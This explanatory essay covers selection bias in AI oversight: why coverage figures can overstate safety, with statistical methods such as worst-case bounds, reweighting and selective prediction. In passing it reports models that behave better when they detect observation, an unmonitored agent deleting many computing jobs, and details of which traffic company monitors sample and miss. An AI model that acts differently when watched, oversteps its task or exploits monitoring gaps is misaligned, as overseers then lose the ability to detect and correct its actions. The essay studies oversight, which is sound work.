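# Selection bias when transparency and oversight reach only the easy cases

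## Coverage, difficulty and risk: the argument that oversight misses the dangerous decisions

Oversight of an AI system means finding out what the system did and judging whether it should have done it. People do part of this work themselves, reading outputs or approving actions one at a time, and leave much of the rest to software. Hardly any organisation checks everything a busy system does, so developers and regulators describe the reach of oversight with a percentage, such as the share of conversations a filter screened or the share of actions a person approved. That share is called the coverage of that form of oversight. A decision here means any single output or action that somebody could have checked, and it is covered if the oversight reached it and uncovered if not.

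Checked decisions are a guide to unchecked ones only if the two groups are similar. When a high percentage of decisions are checked and few problems are reported, people tend to conclude that the rest are probably fine too. They are wrong if whatever kept a decision from being checked is also related to how dangerous it was. Statisticians call the error of treating the checked decisions as representative when they differ from the rest selection bias.

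*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem, which predates AI, in bail and lending, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and researchers who tested credit algorithms only on approved applicants got distorted estimates of their accuracy for applicants in general.

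A starker case comes from medicine, where doctors can confirm some heart disease only with an invasive test that most patients never have. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using the records of patients who had taken the test. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking by risk and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On untested patients they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, so they tended to rank sicker patients as safer. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers had to score the models' rankings of them against serious cardiac events in the following 30 days instead.

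In a hypothetical case, an AI system makes 100,000 decisions, oversight covers 95 percent of them, and reviewers find 19 harmful ones. Covered risk is the average harm per covered decision. If each harmful decision counts as one unit of harm and reviewers recognise every harmful decision they look at, covered risk is 19 in 95,000, or one in 5,000. Uncovered risk is the same average for the other 5,000 decisions, and it is unknown because nobody reviewed them. The risk ratio is uncovered risk divided by covered risk. A ratio of 1 would mean one harmful decision among the 5,000, while a ratio of 19 would mean 19, as many as among the 95,000 reviewed decisions. The coverage rate and the number of harmful decisions found don't determine the ratio, and putting bounds on it takes further assumptions.

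### What the percentage counts

The coverage of the same oversight can vary widely depending on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company's system handles 900 short questions and ten long programming jobs in a day. Each question takes one request and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while each job takes ten requests and 55,000 tokens. Staff estimate the expected harm, which is the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by the cost if it does, at ten cents per question and fifty dollars per job. A filter screens every question and none of the jobs. It therefore covers 99 percent of tasks, 90 percent of requests, 45 percent of tokens and 15 percent of expected harm.

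All four figures are correct, but a judgement about safety needs the last one. It is the only one that logs alone can't supply, because it requires an estimate of harm. Likewise, coverage of the 100,000 decisions above is 95 percent by count, however harmful the uncovered decisions are. Measured by harm, coverage falls from 95 percent at a risk ratio of 1 to 50 percent at a risk ratio of 19.

Real systems show the same spread. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, monitors its own internal use of AI with models or programs that read an AI system's activity and flag what looks harmful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reproduces the rates that the company disclosed. One monitor reads the model's output without the prompt, and it covers all output containing extended reasoning from the common agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model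 work through a task in steps). A second monitor reads prompt and output together. It samples 25 percent of the "impactful" tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from common coding scaffolds, and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach this second monitor at some point. The monitored share of Anthropic's internal agent activity could therefore be given as 100 percent, half, a quarter or 0.2 percent, depending on the monitor, the unit and the kind of traffic.

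The unit of counting also determines which deployments dominate an average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and warns that such a sample over-represents work with long chains of actions, like repeated edits to a file. Counting by turns has the opposite bias, because it gives every turn the same weight however long the agent acts alone. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns ran past 45 minutes in early January 2026, about sixty times as long.

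### Explained, monitored, verified, withheld

Two organisations can report the same coverage in the same unit and still have done quite different things to the decisions they covered.

A decision is explained when someone can see an account of how the system reached it. For language models, this is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, including the chain of thought. An explanation may be false, and even a true one can make a reviewer careless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviews research in which explanations raised people's confidence in a system without improving their decisions. The paper separates a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong recommendations, from the reviewer's criterion, the willingness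 to accept recommendations in general. If explanations only make reviewers more willing to accept recommendations, reviewers will approve more bad ones as well as more good ones.

A monitored decision is one that a person or a monitor has looked at, whether or not they recognised any harm in it. The detection rate is the probability that an overseer who looks at a harmful decision recognises it as harmful. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the precondition of all oversight. They also distinguish oversight from control, which acts before or during a decision to prevent failure. Much oversight comes afterwards and can only repair the damage or help prevent the next failure, so a monitored decision may have already caused harm by the time anyone reviews it.

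Verification requires more, because someone has to establish that the decision was right using a standard independent of the system's own account. For example, they can run the program against its tests or compare the diagnosis with the result of the invasive procedure.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, withholding a decision. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set out the standard formalism in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. A predictor *f* produces answers, and a selector *g* equals 1 when the system answers input *x* and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that *g*(*x*) = 1, or the share of questions answered. Selective risk is the expected loss given that *g*(*x*) = 1, so the error rate that a developer quotes applies only to answered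 questions. When the system abstains, someone else answers the question or no one does, and either can cause harm that the system's error rate leaves out.

### Difficulty, error and severity

A decision that is easy to check can still be disastrous. When an AI agent deletes a company's database, anyone can confirm in seconds that the database is gone, but the loss may be permanent. Conversely, critics could dispute a model's choice of adjective in a poem for years without anyone coming to harm.

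The examples separate three properties that the word "difficult" tends to conflate: how hard a decision is to check, how likely it is to be wrong, and how much harm an error would do (its severity). Expected harm is the probability of error multiplied by severity, so it doesn't depend directly on how hard the decision is to check. The claim that hard-to-check decisions are more dangerous therefore needs empirical evidence.

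Manheim and Homewood keep the properties separate. They propose that documentation of oversight specify the speed, severity and detectability of a failure for each combination of risk and oversight method. They argue that live human review of a language model's changes to a complex codebase is not meaningful, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will affect. A text adventure game arguably needs no oversight at all. Severity also depends partly on whether anyone can undo the error. Banks lose little from some fraud they catch late, because they can still reverse the payment.

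A single event can also raise both an easy question and a hard one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an agent at the company, working without any monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

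How hard a task is to check also differs from how hard it is to do. A program may take weeks to write and minutes to test. Anthropic gives this as one reason software engineers adopted agents first, and notes that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against coverage figures is short:

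1. Oversight reaches the decisions that are easiest or cheapest to check.
2. What makes a decision hard to check also makes it more likely to go wrong or do harm.
3. So uncovered risk exceeds covered risk.
4. So coverage figures overstate safety.

Anthropic's sample directly supports the claim that oversight is concentrated where checking is easy. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Calls on highly complex tasks were thus about two and a half times as likely to have no human involved (33 percent against 13). The company's two explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give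 agents more freedom.

Both percentages are upper bounds, because a Claude model did the classifying and staff checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Less approval also doesn't always mean less supervision. Among Claude Code users, full automatic approval rises from roughly 20 percent of sessions for newcomers to over 40 percent for experienced users, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Nor are complex tasks necessarily harmful. The strongest objection to the first premise is that overseers often know roughly where the danger lies and can focus their effort there instead of on the cases that are easiest to check.

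The second premise is plausible because, on long, novel or expert work, the system makes more errors and its reviewer is less able to spot them. This worry drives research on scalable oversight, the methods by which a weaker supervisor judges the work of a stronger AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, stress the need to test whether such methods keep working as problems get harder and models more capable. But many decisions, such as how to word a poem, are hard to check because they are matters of taste, are long or lack an agreed standard, and none of that makes them dangerous. Some of the worst failures are also obvious.

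Even if both premises hold, uncovered decisions may not be riskier than covered ones, because risk here is an average. The uncovered decisions may include a few very dangerous ones and many trivial ones that nobody thought worth checking, and the trivial ones can pull the average risk below that of the covered decisions. The inference also assumes that difficulty is the main reason decisions go unchecked, when it is only one of several.

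A coverage figure overstates safety only if someone uses it as a measure of safety. A developer writing a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) can check a sample of the uncovered decisions or show that other safeguards limit the damage those decisions can do.

Readers can easily mistake Anthropic's headline figures for evidence that humans oversee the riskiest actions. Of the tool calls in its sample, 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic calls these figures reassuring but adds that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. The roughly 8,000 calls that appeared irreversible could all be among the 27 percent with no apparent human in the loop, or they could all have had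 one. Because the three percentages are separate, they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a human in the loop.

### How decisions escape oversight, and how they attract it

Selection does little damage if analysts can correct for it, which they can do when the uncovered decisions are missing at random. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that coverage be unrelated to harm among decisions with the same recorded features. Suppose reviewers often skip long transcripts, and length is the only thing that links skipping to harm. As long as reviewers read some long transcripts, an analyst can use those to estimate the harm in the long ones they skipped. The ways decisions escape oversight differ in how badly they violate this condition.

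The four-step argument concerns selection by difficulty. Reviewers judge the cases they are able to judge, and Manheim and Homewood list a focus on easily tested failures among the ways pre-deployment checks go wrong. Salem and colleagues had to deal with a mechanical version of this problem in their method, which passes each question through a series of thresholds, from the most specific group it belongs to up to the most general. If the earlier thresholds accept mainly easy questions, the remaining ones are harder on average, and a threshold tuned on the whole group no longer keeps errors within the promised limit.

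Decisions that are simple to judge can still go unchecked when there are too many to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three roles for the human overseer. Approving every decision is the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Watching and stepping in on exceptions is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate performance scales well but catches harm to individuals late. Rubber-stamping makes reported coverage misleading, because coverage stays at 100 percent while the detection rate falls.

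Other decisions escape oversight because somebody has exempted them, for reasons of privacy, access or convenience. To protect customers, Anthropic excluded from its analysis any cluster of activity shared by too few of them, so rare uses do not appear. Companies can also limit what outsiders see. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the internal use of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company could redact its non-public information, and could withdraw silently before approving the use of that information. METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text, but readers would not know if a company had withdrawn.

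An exemption from oversight may cover especially risky work, or it may have little to do with risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's work on containing and monitoring its agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. To measure what models can do, testers of hacking ability use models whose safeguards the company has deliberately reduced, and the company says such tests are unusually likely to produce risky behaviour. Here the reason for the exemption was also a source of the risk. The contractors who rate Claude's answers are a less clear case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon were not running on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's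 August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of what they would have flagged. A later search of the retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse, so the uncovered risk may have been low even though the gap was enormous.

Behaviour that changes under observation can mislead an overseer even when the decisions examined are chosen at random. If a model can tell that it is being watched and behaves better as a result, the covered decisions are safer because they are covered. Adjusting for length, topic or user will not correct for that. This possibility is plausible. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as noting that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

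Finally, overseers can audit cases at random or target those that look risky. The monitoring rates quoted earlier are a form of targeting, with impactful tool calls 125 times as likely to be sampled as tool-using traffic in general. Doctors also target when they send the patients who worry them for the invasive test. Schubert and colleagues show that, among patients with the same unremarkable electrocardiogram, hidden disease is more common in those whom a doctor chose to test, because the doctor had noticed something else, such as the symptoms. The risk ratio is then below 1, and in the invented case one would expect less than one harmful decision among the 5,000 that nobody checked. The heart models still failed in this setting. Because they had learned from tested patients, they could come to treat an unremarkable electrocardiogram as a sign of disease, even though it was not one among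 the patients whom doctors had not tested.

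## What can be inferred about decisions nobody checked

Total risk, the average harm per decision across everything a system did, is a weighted average of covered and uncovered risk. With *c* for coverage:

total risk = *c* × covered risk + (1 − *c*) × uncovered risk

In the running example, *c* is 0.95. Reviewers found 19 harmful decisions among the 95,000 they checked, so covered risk is 0.02 percent. Only uncovered risk is unknown. Anywhere from none to all of the 5,000 unreviewed decisions may have been harmful, so the total lies between 19 and 5,019 in 100,000, or 0.019 to 5.019 percent. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. Charles Manski set out the approach in 1989, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) follows it.

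The gap between the bounds always equals the share of decisions nobody checked, here five percentage points, no matter how many decisions the system makes. The bounds also rely on counting each harmful decision as one unit. If analysts measure harm in money or lives instead, they have to state the most harm a single decision could do, because without that limit there is no upper bound.

### The break-even risk ratio

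Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the risk ratio. In this example, the risk ratio also equals the expected number of harmful unchecked decisions.

| Risk ratio | Harmful decisions nobody checked | Harmful decisions in total | Share of harm uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 34% |
| 19 | 19 | 38 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,019 | 99.6% |

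Half the harm comes from uncovered decisions when *c* × covered risk = (1 − *c*) × uncovered risk, where *c* is the share of decisions covered. The break-even ratio of uncovered risk to covered risk is therefore *c*/(1 − *c*), which is 19 at 95 percent coverage, 99 at 99 percent and 999 at 99.9 percent.

A ratio of 999 is more plausible when harm among covered decisions is rare. At 99.9 percent coverage and the same covered risk, about 20 of the 99,900 covered decisions would be harmful. The other 100 would need to include 20 harmful decisions to match that total. That is hard to believe if they are questions that a filter skipped during a brief outage, but easier to believe if they all come from a single exempted category of dangerous work.

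At low coverage the break-even ratio falls below 1, and most of the harm can follow unchecked decisions even though overseers picked the riskier cases. This happened in the hospital data that Schubert and colleagues used. Of the 2,437 emergency visits that led to the invasive heart test, 49.7 percent were followed by a serious cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 12.7 percent of the 65,854 visits that led to no test. The ratio of untested to tested risk was about 0.26, so doctors did test the sicker patients. But the tested visits made up only 3.6 percent of all these visits, so the break-even ratio was 0.037, and 87 percent of the events followed visits without a test.

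### Why a large selected sample can mislead

People often assume that 95,000 reviewed decisions must at least give a better estimate than a few thousand would. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that shows when they are wrong:

covered average − overall average = ρ × √((1 − *c*)/*c*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across all decisions, between being covered and being harmful. The middle factor depends only on coverage, and the last, σ, is the standard deviation of harm across decisions. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any way of choosing cases, provided the recorded values are right. Harm that reviewers overlook in decisions they read adds a separate error.

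Suppose the risk ratio is 20, so that 39 of the 100,000 decisions are harmful. Reviewers see a rate of 0.020 percent when the true rate is 0.039 percent. The middle factor is 0.229 and σ is 0.0197, which makes ρ about −0.042. That is more than ten times its typical size under random selection, about 0.003, though researchers in most fields would dismiss a correlation this small. Because harm is so rare, ρ would be only −0.086 even if all 39 harmful decisions had gone unchecked.

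Meng converts such correlations into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For the 95,000 reviewed decisions, it is about 9,700. If the system made a thousand times as many decisions with the same rates, the 95 million reviewed ones would be equivalent to a random sample of only about 10,800, because the error from selection does not shrink as volume grows. Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

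The large sample also makes the biased estimate look precise. An analyst who treated the 95,000 decisions as a random sample would compute a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 percent, which excludes the true rate. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

Very high coverage reduces error, but it can still miss much of the harm when harm is rare. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about Meng's result, accepts the intuition that a 99 percent sample has almost no error even if it is somewhat biased, but warns that large samples with lower coverage are not as well protected. At 99.9 percent coverage, if unchecked decisions are 999 times as likely to cause harm as checked ones, the estimated harm rate is off by only 0.02 percentage points but leaves out half the harm.

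Nobody can estimate the correlation ρ from the covered decisions alone, because coverage does not vary among them. Pollsters can calculate it after an election from the official vote count, but most AI developers never get an equivalent count.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for the problem of missing outcomes in bail and lending, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may also have acted on something not in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files match.

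An approval step for an AI agent leaves the same gap, because nobody observes what a refused command would have done. The core problem, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. The gap also has legal consequences. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most.

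Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983. It arises when doctors check a diagnosis more often after a positive screening result than after a negative one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients take a cheap screening test, and 100 of them have the disease. Doctors then give a definitive test to everyone who screens positive, but to only one in ten of those who screen negative.

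| Screening result | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, confirmed by definitive test | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Negative, confirmed by definitive test | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Negative, never confirmed | 36 | 729 | 765 |

The screening test catches 60 of the 100 diseased patients, but among patients with a confirmed diagnosis it seems to catch 60 of 64 (94 percent). It seems to clear only 81 of 171 healthy people (47 percent), when it actually clears 810 of 900 (90 percent).

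The detection rate of a monitor that flags an AI system's actions can look too high in the same way. If staff investigate every flagged action but few unflagged ones, most of the harm they find will be among the flagged actions. If they investigate only flagged actions, the apparent detection rate will be 100 percent, however much harm the monitor misses.

The table's figures can also be corrected. Doctors confirmed one negative result in ten, so counting each confirmed negative as ten turns the 4 and 81 back into 40 and 810 and recovers the true rates. This works only if doctors chose that tenth without regard to disease. If they picked the patients who looked ill, multiplying by ten would overstate the number of cases.

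### Reweighting

The same repair works for oversight when unchecked decisions are missing at random, given their recorded features. Suppose that in the running example reviewers read all 90,000 short transcripts and half of the 10,000 long ones. They find 9 harmful decisions in the short transcripts and 10 in the long ones. If whether a transcript was read is unrelated to harm among transcripts of the same length, each long transcript they read can represent one they skipped, and the 5,000 unread transcripts contain about 10 more harmful decisions. The estimated total rises from 20 harmful decisions to 29, and the risk ratio of unread to read transcripts is 10.

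Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, applied this method to Tesla's crash statistics. From 2018 the company published crash rates for cars using Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers chose when to turn Autopilot on, and mostly did so on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Goodall used a study of drivers in their own cars, in which freeways accounted for 93 percent of miles with Autopilot and 30 percent with active safety features only. Goodall also used a larger driving study, in which there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it.

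Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2021 give 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If *x* is the freeway rate, then 0.93*x* + 0.07 × 2.01*x* = 23.9, so *x* is about 22.3 and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. Ordinary drivers in the larger study drove 28 percent of their miles on freeways, and with that mix the Autopilot rate rises to 38.6. The rate with active safety features only rises much less, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles already had nearly the ordinary mix of roads.

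Over eleven quarters, Autopilot's apparent advantage averaged 43 percent before the adjustment and 10 percent after it. In two of those quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it. Goodall also adjusted for age, since few Tesla owners are under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate. The age adjustment raised the reported rates by about 11 percent. It matters mainly for comparing Teslas with other cars, which Goodall could not do directly because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear.

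The remaining 10 percent may not be due to Autopilot. The freeway shares came from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, and many of the miles were around Boston. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, which are riskier than cruising, so Autopilot miles may be safer than other miles on the same road. Adjusting for road type can't remove that difference. Outsiders also depend on Tesla to keep its categories fixed. Goodall (2023) describes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* how the company revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories.

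Andrews and Oster (2017) state in *Weighting for External Validity* that reweighting solves the problem if the sample and the population differ only in variables that the researcher observes. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, whether a patient got the definitive test depended on both a recorded input and a clinical sign hidden from the model. The model's ranking of untested patients scored 0.378, worse than guessing, and reweighting on the recorded input did not change the score. Reweighting with the true chance of being tested, which took the hidden sign into account, raised it to 0.638, but nobody knows those chances outside a simulation.

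Their heart data suggest that the problem can be partly avoided by training a model to predict conditions that are more likely to show in its input. Models trained to recognise three kinds of heart attack that are more likely to show on an electrocardiogram scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on untested patients. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the electrocardiogram normal, scored 0.310. For AI oversight, this suggests trusting extrapolation from checked to unchecked decisions more when the harm would be visible in the record that the monitor reads.

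Reweighting also needs some covered decisions of every kind, and these can be missing even when no features are hidden. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them are released, reweighting the data on other defendants can't show what they would have done. The company in the first section whose filter screened every question and no programming jobs has the same problem, because the questions contain no information about the jobs.

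De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps with expert judgement. They studied a child-maltreatment hotline where call workers decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year to investigate. When workers would almost always decline to investigate a certain kind of case, the researchers recorded its outcome as harmless. This made little difference to measured accuracy on the real data. The researchers also tested a partly artificial version of the data, in which the workers' confident refusals were correct by design. There, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the rest, and testing it on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. The method assumes that experts are right wherever they agree. An organisation that exempts a category of AI work because everybody considers it safe makes the same assumption, usually without testing it.

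### Reviewers who check different amounts

When hidden features matter, differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. Some judges release more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases more or less by chance. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction. Researchers start with the most lenient judge, whose releases reveal the most outcomes, and let an algorithm choose which of the released defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare how many released defendants failed to appear or reoffended under the algorithm and under the stricter judge. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025), this work on bail showed that algorithms could outperform some judges.

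The idea carries over to oversight if a company assigns transcripts to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 50,000 of the 100,000 decisions. One reads 49,000 and finds 14 harmful decisions, while the other reads 46,000 and finds 5. Coverage is still 95 percent and the total found is still 19. But the first reviewer's share is a random half of all the decisions, so its bounds apply to the whole. That share contains between 14 and 1,014 harmful decisions in 50,000, or 0.028 to 2.028 percent. The upper bound falls by more than half, and the lower bound rises above the naive estimate of 0.020 percent. Chance could account for part of the difference between 14 and 5, so a real analysis would need somewhat wider bounds.

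Transcripts have to be assigned to reviewers in a way that is unrelated to hidden danger. A lottery ensures this, but an informal habit of giving hard transcripts to the best reviewer does not. The reviewers also have to recognise harm equally well. If the second reviewer overlooked more of it, the comparison would mix differences in detection with differences in coverage.

An exact answer, rather than bounds, requires one more assumption. In bail decisions, how much more willing lenient judges are than strict ones to release a defendant must be unrelated to the defendant's hidden risk. This is doubtful, because judges probably agree about the safest and most dangerous defendants and differ over those in between. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for exact answers overly strong and derive bounds for cases where they fail.

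### Sensitivity analysis and random checks

An analyst who has no usable differences between reviewers can still ask how bad the uncovered decisions would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 100 of 100,000 decisions were harmful. Reviewers checked 95,000 and found 19 harmful ones, so the claim fails only if at least 81 of the 5,000 uncovered decisions were harmful. The uncovered decisions would then have to be harmful at 81 times the rate of the reviewed ones, a risk ratio of 81. Debating whether that ratio is believable is more useful than debating whether 95 percent coverage is high.

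Knowledge of the system can inform that judgement. If a single feature explains the whole difference between covered and uncovered decisions, it must change risk by at least the ratio in question. Road type changed crash risk about twofold, so it could not produce a ratio of 81 on its own. In the first section's invented company, though, a programming job carried 500 times the expected harm of a question. Past data can also help. Meng suggests using the correlations measured after one election as a plausible range for the next, and a developer could use earlier audits of uncovered decisions in the same way. All of this assumes that future decisions, and present ones nobody checked, are no worse than the range the analyst chose.

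Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues work out when an existing algorithm must be inferior whatever those outcomes are, and construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups of people it affects and no less fair. It can therefore be clear which of two systems to use even when the bounds on how well a system performs are wide.

Checking a random sample of the unchecked decisions is the remedy that requires the fewest assumptions about why they went unchecked. If reviewers randomly sample the 5,000 and find that a share *p* is harmful, the estimated total of harmful decisions is 19 + 5,000*p*, with a margin of error that depends on the number of checks and how rare the harm is. As Meng argues for surveys, a small random sample deserves far more weight than its size suggests, because whether a decision is harmful doesn't affect its chance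 of being selected.

Random checks require that records of the unchecked decisions exist and that reviewers can judge them. The second requirement is harder to meet if the decisions went unchecked because they were difficult. Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful decision in ordinary work but only one in four in the work they had been skipping. If a random check led them to estimate 5 harmful decisions among the 5,000 they had skipped, the true number would be about 20, and more than half the harm would have come from unchecked decisions.

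## Systems that answer only when they are confident

Selective prediction systems answer only when they are confident enough. They favour easy cases by design, so the effects of this selection are unusually clear and easy to measure. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a developer can make a system answer every test question, including those it would decline in use, and grade all the answers.

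### When to decline

The standard rule for when to decline comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 assigned a cost to declining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the aim as minimising expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and passing the question to a person costs $5. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*) × $100 on average, so it should answer only when *p* is above 95 percent. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of declining to the cost of an error.

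Chow's rule can account for severity because its formula includes the cost of an error. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 99.95 percent. A developer who applies one 95 percent threshold to everything will release a potentially ruinous answer at 96 percent confidence and send a trivial one at 94 percent to a person. The language-model studies discussed below count every error equally, so their figures measure how often a system is wrong but not how serious its errors are.

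Chow's rule also assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

### The risk-coverage curve

To measure the effect of a confidence threshold, researchers rank a system's answers by confidence and calculate the error rate among the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent and so on, up to 100 percent. They plot these error rates as a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of questions answered. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) includes such a curve for a model that reads reports of medical trials and judges whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or did neither. The model's error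 rate was 7.3 percent on all 1,218 test questions and 2.6 percent among its most confident 80 percent of answers. The most confident 35 percent contained no errors.

In Li's counts, the model made 89 errors in total, 25 of them in the top 80 percent of answers, so 64 of the 243 answers below the threshold were wrong. That is an error rate of 26 percent, about 10 times the rate above the threshold. Someone told only that the system's answers were 97.4 percent accurate would not know how much worse it did on the other questions.

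The area under the curve is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Li's model scored 0.0128. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the same answers would have scored about 0.0028.

Comparing systems by accuracy alone is misleading when they answer different shares of the questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first looks more accurate, but the second might do as well on the 5 percent it is most confident about. The researchers therefore compared systems that answered the same share of questions. A model trained to abstain made fewer errors than the original model with a confidence threshold, but it was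 hardly better at choosing what to decline. With the best measure of confidence, about 84 percent of the questions that either system declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

Which cases these systems answer depends on how they measure confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a record of a model's past tasks, how confident it was on each, and whether it was right. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model was about equally confident and calculates the share it got right. It then shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the share.

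On four sets of reasoning questions, 98 percent of the most confident tenth of answers were correct, compared with 28 percent of the least confident tenth. When the researchers instead asked the model how confident it was, accuracy in the top tenth was 90 percent. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, withholding the least confident tenth of answers raised the accuracy of the rest by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.5 to 89.2 percent, was for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a test of AI agents.

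On the reasoning questions, the least confident fifth of answers contained half of all the errors. Answers in that fifth were therefore four times as likely to be wrong as the rest, so confidence sorted the answers well. But if people checked the whole fifth and corrected every mistake, half the errors would remain, all among the answers in which the system was more confident.

### What the guarantee promises

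A threshold that worked on past questions may have worked by luck. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv dealt with this problem in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method needs a trained model, a target error rate and a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each threshold it tries, the method counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks a threshold whose limit is below the target, after tightening the limits to allow for having tried several thresholds. Conformal methods, such as the one Salem and colleagues build on, offer a similar promise. With α as the target and δ as the accepted chance of failure, it is:

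P(answer is wrong | confidence ≥ threshold) ≤ α, with probability at least 1 − δ

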